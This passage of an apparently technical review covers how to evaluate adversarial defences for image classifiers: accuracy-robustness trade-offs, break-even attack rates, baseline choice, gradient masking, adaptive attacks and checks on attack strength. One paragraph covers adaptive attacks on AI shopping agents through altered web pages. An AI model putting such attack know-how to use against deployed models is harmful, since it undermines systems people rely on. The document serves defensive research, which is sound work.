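The bound comes from counting inputs. The reliable feature is wrong on 5,000 of 100,000 inputs, and the classifier must follow the weak features to get those right. At 99% clean accuracy it makes only 1,000 errors in total, so it can follow the reliable feature on at most a fifth of the 5,000. The attacker shifts the weak features of the other 95,000 inputs to make them statistically identical to those 5,000. The classifier still follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time, so it gets at most 19,000 of the 95,000 right. On the original 5,000, the attack leaves both kinds of feature pointing to the wrong class.

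More data or better training can't help here, because the bound applies to every possible classifier. Tsipras and colleagues offer only suggestive evidence that real images resemble the toy data. On MNIST, letting an ordinary classifier use more of the weakly predictive pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. They also found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, but reduced it on the full training sets. If the loss came only from a shortage of data, we would expect the opposite.

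### The reply from separated classes

Yang and colleagues argue that real images are different because their classes lie far apart. They measured the largest difference in any pixel value between each image and the closest image of another class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, converted to the pixel scale from 0 to 255. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual budget |
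|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 188 | 207 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 56 | 8 |
| SVHN | 24 | 28 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 57 | 1.3 |

The figures leave out a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 in some pixel value. An attacker with a budget of 8 therefore leaves an image within 8 of its original and at least 46 from any image of another class, so a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class would always be right. Yang and colleagues proved this for any data whose classes are at least twice the budget apart, and concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic". They note that Tsipras and colleagues' data do not meet this condition, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and normal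 distributions have unlimited tails.

The proof requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, though, and nobody has more than a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect images that are close to another class to be too rare to matter. The toy data show why that inference is risky. Two inputs from different classes differ in each of 10,000 weak features by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Even the closest of a billion such pairs would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, far more than the perturbation budget of 0.06. A sample of the toy data would therefore pass the separation test easily, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the distribution it came from. The measurements show that the benchmark images themselves don't force a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but not whether any rule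 does well on both for new images.

Even if such a rule exists, learning it may be much harder than learning one that is only accurate. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that for some separated data, the number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number needed for an accurate one doesn't. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images. Dropout, a standard remedy for such gaps, switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised the defended network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%, so at least some of the loss came from the training method. The undefended network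 with dropout was still more accurate on clean images, at 96.7%.

Not all data are separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found five that contain examples with nearly identical features but different labels. In the worst case, only 68% of the data was separated.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent theoretical work is mostly about when robustness conflicts with clean accuracy. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, take up Nakkiran's earlier argument that the conflict arises because the family of classifiers is too simple, which would also explain why Mądry and colleagues' small networks collapsed. They prove that in two-class problems where the classifier can draw any boundary, the best robust classifier's boundary lies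 within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal boundary for clean inputs, or proportional to $\epsilon$ if the ideal boundary is smooth.

This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because the theorem assumes smoothly varying data, while the toy data's reliable feature takes only two values. The theorem limits how far the boundary moves but not the number of errors, since a small shift can misclassify many inputs if they lie near the boundary. With finite data, the guarantee needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-Cd}$ samples, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8, even $C = 1.5$ gives a sample count with more than 6,900 digits.

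*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data from mixtures of normal distributions, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy unchanged in some cases and lowers it by a fixed amount in others.

Experimental results are mixed too. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) increased the share of clean examples in training on CIFAR-10. In a larger network, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points and accuracy at a budget of 8 fell by 1.6, which is consistent with a trade-off between the two. In a smaller network, clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points and accuracy at the same budget rose by 1.4. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

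Some papers use the theory to excuse their own results. *FrameShield* (2025), which presents a defence for systems that detect unusual events in video, attributes its loss of clean accuracy to an "inherent characteristic" of adversarial training. Its evidence is that the same system performs well when trained without attacks. This shows that adversarial training caused the loss, but another form of training might have caused a smaller one. No theorem predicts how many points a particular defence must lose on real data, so the evaluator has to measure the loss.

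### When the defended model becomes the better choice

Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a fraction $q$ of inputs is attacked and the rest arrive unaltered. A model's overall accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R,$$

which Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, call the correct classification rate. Let $\Delta_C$ be the clean accuracy that the defended model loses relative to the baseline, and $\Delta_R$ the robust accuracy that it gains. The defended model is better overall when its gain on attacked inputs outweighs its loss on the others:

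$$q\,\Delta_R > (1-q)\,\Delta_C.$$

Solving for $q$ gives the break-even point:

$$q^* = \frac{\Delta_C}{\Delta_C + \Delta_R}.$$

Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network is 7.9 points less accurate on clean inputs than the undefended network, but it classifies 45.8% of attacked inputs correctly. If the undefended network gets every attacked input wrong, the two networks are equally accurate overall when $7.9/(7.9+45.8)$, or 14.7%, of inputs are attacked. With 5% of inputs attacked, the undefended network would be right on 90.4% of all inputs and the defended one on 85.2%. With 30% attacked, the figures would be 66.6% and 74.9%. Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even point for these networks at about 17%, which implies that the defence adds about 39 points of accuracy under attack, rather than 45.8.

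The true break-even point may be higher, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. If a stronger attack cut the defended network's accuracy to 30%, $q^*$ would rise from 14.7% to 20.8%. The break-even point also applies only to attackers who stay within the threat model. If an attacker's changes defeat both models equally, $\Delta_R$ is zero and the defence never raises overall accuracy.

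With several models to choose from, each may be best over a different range. Yang and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 networks, of which only four are ever the best choice:

| Share of inputs attacked | Best model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9.7% | Baseline | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| 9.7% to 19.3% | Locally linear regularisation | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| 19.3% to 35.9% | TRADES, weight 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% |
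| Above 35.9% | TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

The last threshold is fragile because the two TRADES networks differ by only one or two points on each measure. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model beats the baseline once attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. A third model, whose clean and robust accuracy both fall between those of the other two, is not the best choice at any attack rate.

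The attack rate may itself depend on the model, since attackers can stop if they rarely succeed. In Samsinger and colleagues' analysis, a rational attacker attacks whenever the chance of success exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of an attack} + \text{penalty for failure}}{\text{reward for success} + \text{penalty for failure}}.$$

If an attack costs one cent, success brings ten dollars and failure carries no penalty, attacking is profitable on average when the success rate is above 0.1%. No defence in the table brings the success rate close to that level. Samsinger and colleagues therefore expect attackers to attack every input they control, so $q$ becomes the share of inputs under attackers' control. The researchers suggest that this share could be as low as 1%, in which case the undefended model would be the better choice in all these examples.

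That conclusion depends on treating all errors as equally costly, which Samsinger and colleagues admit is a simplification. Carlini and colleagues likewise advise considering the cost of an error as well as the probability of an attack. If an error on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an error on an unaltered one, the gain counts $k$ times and the break-even point becomes

$$q^* = \frac{\Delta_C}{\Delta_C + k\,\Delta_R}.$$

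For Mądry and colleagues' networks, again assuming that the undefended one gets nothing right under attack, this gives:

| Cost ratio $k$ | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.3% |
| 1 | 14.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.17% |

If a successful attack lets malware into a hospital's network, $k$ could be very large and the defence worthwhile even when attacks are rare. Errors on unaltered inputs can also differ in severity. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting a spam message through, so a spam filter's $\Delta_C$ should count the two kinds of error separately and weight each by the harm it does. In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) later loosened several assumptions in earlier work that they considered unrealistic.

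### Combined scores

The average of clean and robust accuracy is the overall accuracy when half of all inputs are attacked ($q = 0.5$) and all errors count equally, so ranking models by it can mislead when the attack rate is different. Of Yang and colleagues' ten CIFAR-10 networks, TRADES with weight 6 has the highest average, at 66.5%, and the baseline has the lowest, at 46.9%. But the baseline is the best of the ten for anyone who expects fewer than 9.7% of inputs to be attacked and treats all errors alike.

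An equal average still ranks the models correctly for some users, such as those who expect 1% of inputs to be attacked and consider each error on them 99 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Other weights suit other combinations of $q$ and $k$, so whoever sets the weights makes the decision for everyone who reads the score. Bunzel keeps the drawbacks and benefits of each defence separate for a similar reason, calling the trade-off "inherently two-dimensional". Readers who have the clean and robust accuracy of both models can work out the break-even point for themselves, based on how harmful they consider each kind of error, but they can't recover those four numbers from two averages.

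## Choosing the baseline and measuring what the defence costs

The clean-accuracy gap is the defended model's clean accuracy minus a baseline model's, in percentage points, so it is negative when the defended model is less accurate. Its size depends heavily on the baseline. For Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network, the gap is −7.9 against their own undefended network but −12.2 against the best undefended result on CIFAR-10, which is 99.5%.

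The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To measure the effect of a defence, an evaluator needs a baseline that differs from the defended model only in lacking the defence. Someone deciding whether to deploy the defended model should compare it with the best undefended model they could run instead, even if its design is different.

### RobustBench

Most published comparisons of defended image classifiers take their figures from RobustBench, a public set of leaderboards that also offers many of its models for download. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set out its rules in *RobustBench*. Each leaderboard has one dataset and one budget. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4 for ImageNet and 8 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The budget of 8 is usually written 8/255 because the models work with pixel values from 0 to 1. Other leaderboards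 use the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with a budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The organisers attack every submitted model themselves with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, they list that result as the "best known" robust accuracy. They exclude models that have zero gradients, give random answers or run an optimisation loop for each input, because these features often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness.

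These rules fix the attack and the test images, but not how developers build or train their models. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared 17 of the ImageNet models with human judgments. They declined to attribute differences between models to architecture, because the models also differed in training method, pretraining and data.

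### What the two models should share

The pairs below, from RobustBench, show how much such choices matter. Each pair consists of two defended networks from the same paper, so the differences between them don't come from adding a defence.

| What changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 | 83.5% → 88.5% | 56.7% → 64.2% |
| Training data: extra real images added | 85.3% → 91.1% | 57.1% → 65.9% |
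| Training method: averaging of the network's parameters added | 90.6% → 91.2% | 61.6% → 62.5% |
| Augmentation: automatic image distortions added (CIFAR-100) | 65.8% → 65.9% | 31.9% → 32.5% |

The numbers in a name such as WideResNet-70-16 give the network's depth in layers and its relative width. If a developer puts a new defence on this large network and compares it with an earlier defence on the 18-layer one, about 7.5 points of the new defence's apparent gain in robust accuracy come from the architecture. Comparing the large defended network with a small undefended baseline also understates how much clean accuracy the defence loses, since the larger network would probably have been more accurate without the defence too. *RobustART*, a 2021 benchmark, tried to avoid this problem by training all its architectures with aligned settings.

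Larger models also tended to have lower evasion rates among ordinary models. Across the 36 image models that Zimmerli and colleagues attacked, the evasion rate was on average 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't cleanly separate the two effects.

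Extra training data made the biggest difference in the table, 5.8 points of clean accuracy and 8.7 points of robust accuracy. RobustBench flags models with extra data for this reason, but the flag doesn't cover synthetic images, which another network generates. The top CIFAR-10 model used 300 million of them, or 6,000 for every real training image. It has no flag, so a reader has to check the notes to learn this.

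Differences in training data can hide a loss of clean accuracy caused by a defence. RobustBench lists an undefended WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a defended network of the same architecture on the $\ell_2$ leaderboard has 95.16%. The defended network's developers had added synthetic images to its training data. Measuring the defence's own effect on clean accuracy would require an undefended network trained on the same images.

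Changing the model size and training data can change which architecture looks better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained two families of image network, ViT and ConvNeXt. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt had the higher accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, at 54.2% against 52.5%. With larger versions of both networks and 400 million more images from the web, ViT was ahead, at 62.2% against 58.5%. Either change could have caused the reversal. In a more controlled test, they trained one ViT on a larger dataset without increasing the number of training samples it saw. Its clean accuracy rose by 1.0 percentage points and its robust accuracy by 1.4.

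Augmentation and tuning usually have smaller effects, but the leads that papers report can be just as small. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that smaller training batches alone improved robustness by about 1%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a lead of 0.46 points over the strongest published fast method. The researchers followed an existing benchmark's protocol exactly, which rules out many mismatches, but they tuned their own method separately for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and did not retrain any of the rival methods. A lead this small could come from the extra tuning.

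The undefended baseline needs a good training recipe too. The original WideResNet paper reports 96.0% clean accuracy for the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points more than RobustBench's undefended version. A defended WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy therefore has a gap of −3.6 or −2.3 points, depending on which undefended model is the baseline.

Developers also choose a checkpoint, the saved state of the network that they test. Adversarially trained networks often reach their highest robust accuracy before the end of training and then lose some of it. Comparing the best checkpoint of a new defence with the last checkpoint of an old one therefore favours the new defence. The protocol in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift* avoids this by attacking held-out validation images after every pass through the training data and keeping the best checkpoint. Choosing by results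 on the test images would inflate the final score, because the winning checkpoint's lead would be partly luck on those images.

The test items must match as well. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, while Reznik and colleagues give results on a different sample of 1,000. All 19 RobustBench models in their study have higher robust accuracy on the smaller sample, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. The top two also swap places:

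| Model | RobustBench, 5,000 images | Reznik and colleagues, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIR Swin-L | 59.68% | 61.4% |
| ARES Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.3% |

If someone tested a new defence on the 1,000 images and took the older results from RobustBench, the new defence could appear two points better solely because it was tested on different images.

Finally, the baseline and defended models should have the same task. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) found that adversarial training cut the average attack success rate against network intrusion detectors from 0.56 to 0.25. But the baseline models chose between "Normal" and "Attack", while the defended ones had a third label, "Adversarial", for altered attacks, so some of the improvement may come from the extra label. Testing a two-label model trained on the same altered traffic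 would separate the effect of the label from that of the training.

### Removing the defence and attacking again

Many defences are packages. A developer might combine adversarial training, synthetic data and a new component, then report one robust accuracy for all three. An ablation finds out what the new component contributes:

1. Remove the component and keep everything else.
2. Retrain the network if the component took part in training.
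3. Attack both versions again, with attacks suited to each.
4. Compare their clean and robust accuracy.

Step 3 needs new adversarial examples for the reduced model, because those made for the full one may transfer poorly.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) evaluates an add-on defence for adversarially trained networks, using the same adversarially trained network without the add-on as the baseline. On one small CIFAR-10 network, the add-on improved accuracy under an ensemble of attacks by 4.99%. If the baseline had been an undefended network, the measured improvement would also have included the effect of the adversarial training.

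An ablation can overstate a component's benefit if its attacks are too weak. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, seemed to raise the robust accuracy of RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse then lowered accuracy to 73.10%, which is 0.6 points below the figure for the network without it.

Training is also partly random, so one run of each version may not be enough. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift* studies fast adversarial training, in which a network can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks. Without the proposed safeguard, this collapse occurs in about half of all runs, so an ablation with a single run would miss the problem about half the time. With the safeguard, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. That is encouraging, but a method that fails half the time would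 also complete four runs without a collapse with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%.

### Earlier defences at their current accuracy

A new defence also needs comparing with older ones, but the robust accuracies in older papers are often too high because the attacks were weaker. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported about 58% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network in 2020, and RobustBench later measured 53.42% using AutoAttack. A new defence that reaches 55% under AutoAttack would therefore be about 1.6 points better than that network, even though 55% is about three points below the accuracy originally reported.

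The opposite mistake is to test the new defence only with a weak attack, which overstates its advantage. If its developer measures 57% accuracy under that attack and compares it with the baseline's re-evaluated 53.42%, most or all of the lead may come from the weaker attack. Each figure should be the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has produced against that defence. Even then, more people have usually tried to break the older defence, so a new one's narrow lead may not last.

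### What VanillaBench measured

Bunzel built VanillaBench because papers on defences rarely report how accurate an undefended model would have been. It compares the clean accuracy of 186 models from four RobustBench leaderboards with that of several undefended references.

Most of the reference accuracies come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. For each dataset, Bunzel took the best result, the median and the median of the top ten, first for all entries and then only for those marked as using no extra data. The other two references are the best result up to the year the defended model appeared, and the accuracy of an undefended network of the same architecture, or of a similar one where no exact match had a published accuracy. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points, and its Papers with Code figures cover all entries.

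| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

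On average, the defended models are less accurate than every reference. Comparing them with a reference of the same architecture, instead of with the best model, removes more than a third of the 12-point gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about half of the gap on ImageNet. The gap to the best model is therefore a poor estimate of how much the defence itself reduces accuracy.

Restricting the best result to the defended model's year of publication changes the mean gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 only from −12.01 to −11.92, because undefended accuracy had already reached 99.37% by 2019.

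### How far to trust the averages

The best undefended models had a large advantage in training data. The 91.0% reference for ImageNet belongs to CoCa, which its developers pretrained on billions of images. Excluding entries with extra data should have removed CoCa, but the best result stays at 91.0%, so it evidently remained in the list. Bunzel acknowledges that the website's labels are imperfect and that its CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries, which makes their medians sensitive to single results.

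The architecture matches are better, but 94 of the 184 are approximate. For example, Bunzel matches the WideResNet-70-16 with a WideResNet-40-8, which has 30 fewer layers and half the width. On the $\ell_2$ leaderboard, some defended networks have clean accuracy up to 0.40 points higher than this smaller substitute. Their defences may still have reduced clean accuracy, especially as the network with the largest lead also had extra training data.

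On CIFAR-100, the same substitution appears to use a baseline accuracy from the wrong dataset. Bunzel puts a defended WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its match, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, −34.48 points, implies the same baseline. Giving the six WideResNet-70-16 networks on this leaderboard the 80.75% baseline that Bunzel uses for the WideResNet-28-10 would shrink the mean gap from −17.47 to about −15.2 points. With exact matches only, the mean is −13.96, though this covers just ten models. CIFAR-100 still has the largest mean matched gap of the four settings, but −17.47 overstates it.

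The ImageNet average has a smaller problem, because one of the 30 "robust" models is RobustBench's undefended ResNet-50. The mean clean accuracy is 73.12% only if that network is included. It is also the one ImageNet model that beat its match, by 0.39 points (76.52% against 76.13%), because the match is an undefended ResNet-50 too. Excluding it widens the matched gap from −8.52 to about −8.8 points.

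The averages also include old and weak defences. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 have robust accuracies below 1.4%. Removing them raises mean robust accuracy from 53.4% to 55.7% but hardly changes the gap to the best model, which goes from −12.0 to −12.2. Removing only a five-layer network from research on provable robustness, which has just 44.73% clean accuracy, changes the gap more, to −11.6.

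On CIFAR-10, the most robust defended models lose less clean accuracy than defended models do on average. The ten most robust at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best undefended model, while all 98 average 12.01 points below it. On ImageNet, the top ten are still 13.06 points below the best undefended model. Bunzel chose these models by their AutoAttack results rather than their best known robust accuracy, so MeanSparse comes first on CIFAR-10, ahead of the more robust network its developers added it to.

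### Stronger models missing from the averages

The newest model in VanillaBench dates from 2024, and the models it omits matter most on ImageNet. It leaves out Wang, Li and colleagues' largest network, also from 2024, because that network isn't on RobustBench's ImageNet list. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with a previous best robust accuracy of 59.6%.

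Including this defended model would overturn Bunzel's finding that no defended ImageNet model beats any of the Papers with Code references. Its clean accuracy is 7.1 points below that of the best undefended model but 1.3 points above the median. However, its developers trained it on more than a billion additional images and report no undefended version trained on the same data, so the effect of its defence on clean accuracy is unknown.

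*Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends adversarial training to models that combine images and text, applying it both when the model learns to match images with captions and when it later learns to follow instructions. On CIFAR-10, a 2024 network still ranks first in a RobustBench table from April 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The November 2026 work on fast adversarial training reached 50.45%, but with a much smaller network, so the two figures are weak evidence about which training method is better.

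Testing defended and undefended models under one protocol would remove some of VanillaBench's problems, and Bunzel recommends it for future work. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) had already done this for ImageNet with 55 models, some trained normally and some adversarially. But a common protocol can't remove differences in the models' training data. That requires training an undefended version of each defended model on the same data.

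## When a failed attack does not show robustness

An attack can fail because the defence makes evading inputs harder to find, even though it removes none of them. Measured robust accuracy then rises, but true robust accuracy does not change.

### How a defence can block an attack but not evasion

A gradient-based attack needs a gradient that leads towards an evading input. Gradient masking takes that guidance away, and a developer can cause it by accident. Suppose a model has two classes, and the correct one leads the other by a score of $m$. The usual training loss is $L = \log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope is

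$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At a lead of 5, the slope is about −0.0067, which is small but usable because PGD needs only the sign. If all the model's scores are multiplied by 30, the highest score still belongs to the same class for every input, so clean accuracy and true robust accuracy do not change. But the lead is now 150, and the slope has shrunk to about $10^{-65}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then never leaves its starting point on such an image, so the evaluator measures accuracy under a little random noise and the model looks robust.

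Some defences include a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. Changing a value from 100 to 101 has no effect, so the gradient is zero. But changing it from 111 to 113 moves the rounded value from 96 to 128, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can sometimes shift what the network receives by 32. The rounding keeps the attack from finding the evading inputs and may even have created new ones. For steps that leave the input roughly unchanged, Carlini and colleagues suggest running the step exactly but ignoring it when computing the gradient.

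*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the output jumps repeatedly and the gradient is accurate only up to the next jump.

Randomness causes a different problem. If the defence adds fresh noise to every input, the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it, and successive steps partly cancel out. The standard answer is to average over $n$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the randomness:

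$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x), y\big).$$

With 100 independent draws, the random part of the gradient is typically a tenth as large as with one.

Sometimes an attack fails only because of its settings. An attack that starts from the original image and takes five steps of size 1 can change each pixel value by at most 5, so it can't use a full budget of 8. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks at that budget to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and they cite a case that took a million steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

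An attack may also fail because it optimizes the wrong quantity. Suppose it minimizes only the score of the correct class. One altered image gives the correct class a score of 2 and its closest rival 1, so the model still classifies it correctly. Another gives the correct class 4 and a rival 4.5, so it evades the model. The attack would select the first image because its correct-class score is lower. More steps would not help, because even a perfect search would make the same choice. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between loss and success in many of the evaluations they examined.

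An attack with default settings is prone to all of these failures because its designers tuned it on earlier models. To build an adaptive attack, the evaluator works out why existing attacks might fail on this defence and changes them to overcome the obstacle. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) gives an example with AI agents shopping on web pages that an attacker has altered. Under an attack that ignored the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression as the defence and 39.6% with added random noise. Adaptive attacks lowered these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drop is far too large to be chance. For JPEG compression, the uncertainty interval was 28.3% to 51.7% before and 1.7% to 16.7% after.

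### Replaying the baseline's adversarial examples

An easy way to test a defence is to generate adversarial examples against the baseline and run the defended model on them. This nearly always makes the defence look better than it is, because the attacker optimised the examples against the baseline's weaknesses, and the defended model's weaknesses are at least slightly different. Even an undefended network retrained from another random start would usually resist some of them. The comparison is also unequal, because only the baseline faces an attack designed for it. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network had 86.0% accuracy on examples made against an undefended copy, but 45.8% under a direct attack.

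Carlini and colleagues say there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum. They still recommend testing the defended model on adversarial examples made against another model, because this test doesn't use the defended model's gradients, so masking them doesn't block it. If these examples succeed more often than a direct white-box attack, the direct attack has a fault.

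Replaying is most informative when the source model is as similar as possible to the defended one. If the defence adds layers to a baseline, that baseline is a good source. An adversarially trained network is also a good source, and examples that fool several source models transfer better still. Carlini and colleagues also advise using examples that the source model misclassifies with high confidence, because those that barely cross its decision boundary are the most likely to fail on another model.

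### Checks on the attack

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of errors they had seen in real evaluations. Several of its checks rely on facts that must hold for any model, so a violation proves that something is wrong with the attack even if nobody knows the true robust accuracy.

For example, a larger budget can never help the defender, since every change permitted at a budget of 4 is also permitted at 8. Take these invented results for a model with ten equally common classes:

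| Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 16 | 55% |
| 128 | 38% |

The 66% robust accuracy at a budget of 8 must be too high, because the adversarial examples from the smaller budget are still valid there and limit it to at most 62%. The error is larger in the last row, where a budget of 128 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey. That leaves at most 10% accuracy, so the attack missed evading inputs for at least 28% of the images. It probably missed some at a budget of 8 too, where they are harder to find. This is why the checklist includes a curve that extends until the attack succeeds on every input. With no limit, the attacker can replace the input with an image of another class, so any success rate below 100% is an error.

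If an attack has run for enough steps, adding more should not raise its success rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this by doubling the number of steps. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under attack fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when they went from 7 steps to 20, so 7 had not been enough. There is little reason to limit the number of steps, as few real attackers could compute 100 but not 1,000. However, an attack can stop improving without having found the worst case, and one with a zero gradient levels off immediately. Smooth loss curves are also weak evidence of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing and found similar average loss curves in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

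White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also use the gradient. If an attack without gradients succeeds where PGD fails, the gradient is probably misleading. The two attacks should be compared image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the black-box attack works. Similarly, an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and any competent attack should beat random guessing within the budget. These comparisons can miss the problem in randomised defences, because the randomness also disrupts the usual black-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to a single value first. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it, probably another fault in the attack.

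Finally, the same attack should break the baseline. If an undefended network keeps 60% accuracy at a budget where such networks normally drop to almost zero, the attack code is faulty and its result on the defended model is worthless. A stricter check removes only the parts of the defence that are supposed to provide security and keeps any supporting changes. If the model still seems robust, those changes are obstructing the attack. Breaking the baseline is only weak evidence that an attack is adequate, because one step of FGSM breaks many undefended networks but is a poor test of a defended one.

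Carlini and colleagues describe the checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and Mądry and colleagues' evaluation of one of the strongest defences then known doesn't satisfy them all. The checks are also passive. They rely on signs of a bad attack in its results, and a bad attack may not produce any.

### Planting an evading input

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test. They modify the defended model so that an evading input certainly exists, then run the original attack to see whether it finds one. For each test image, the procedure is:

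1. Create many slightly altered copies well inside the budget, and one or more copies exactly at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another.
3. Check that the new classifier separates the two groups perfectly. If it doesn't, skip the image.
4. Attack the new classifier, starting from the original image, with the attack used in the evaluation.
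5. Try about the same number of random changes, to measure how hard the task was.

Every edge copy is now an evading input within the budget. If the attack finds none, it is too weak. The researchers keep the earlier layers so that anything in them that obstructs the attack will still obstruct it. They also rescale the new layer so that its scores have the same range as the original's, since very large or small scores can defeat an attack.

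An attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. One attack scored 4%, which they traced to a programming error that let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. After they fixed the error and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 100% and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

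Another failed defence tries to detect and reject altered images, but its developers tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an input that fools the classifier but that the detector rejects. An attack that doesn't account for the detector may pass one of the two tests by chance but should have difficulty passing both. The developers' attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

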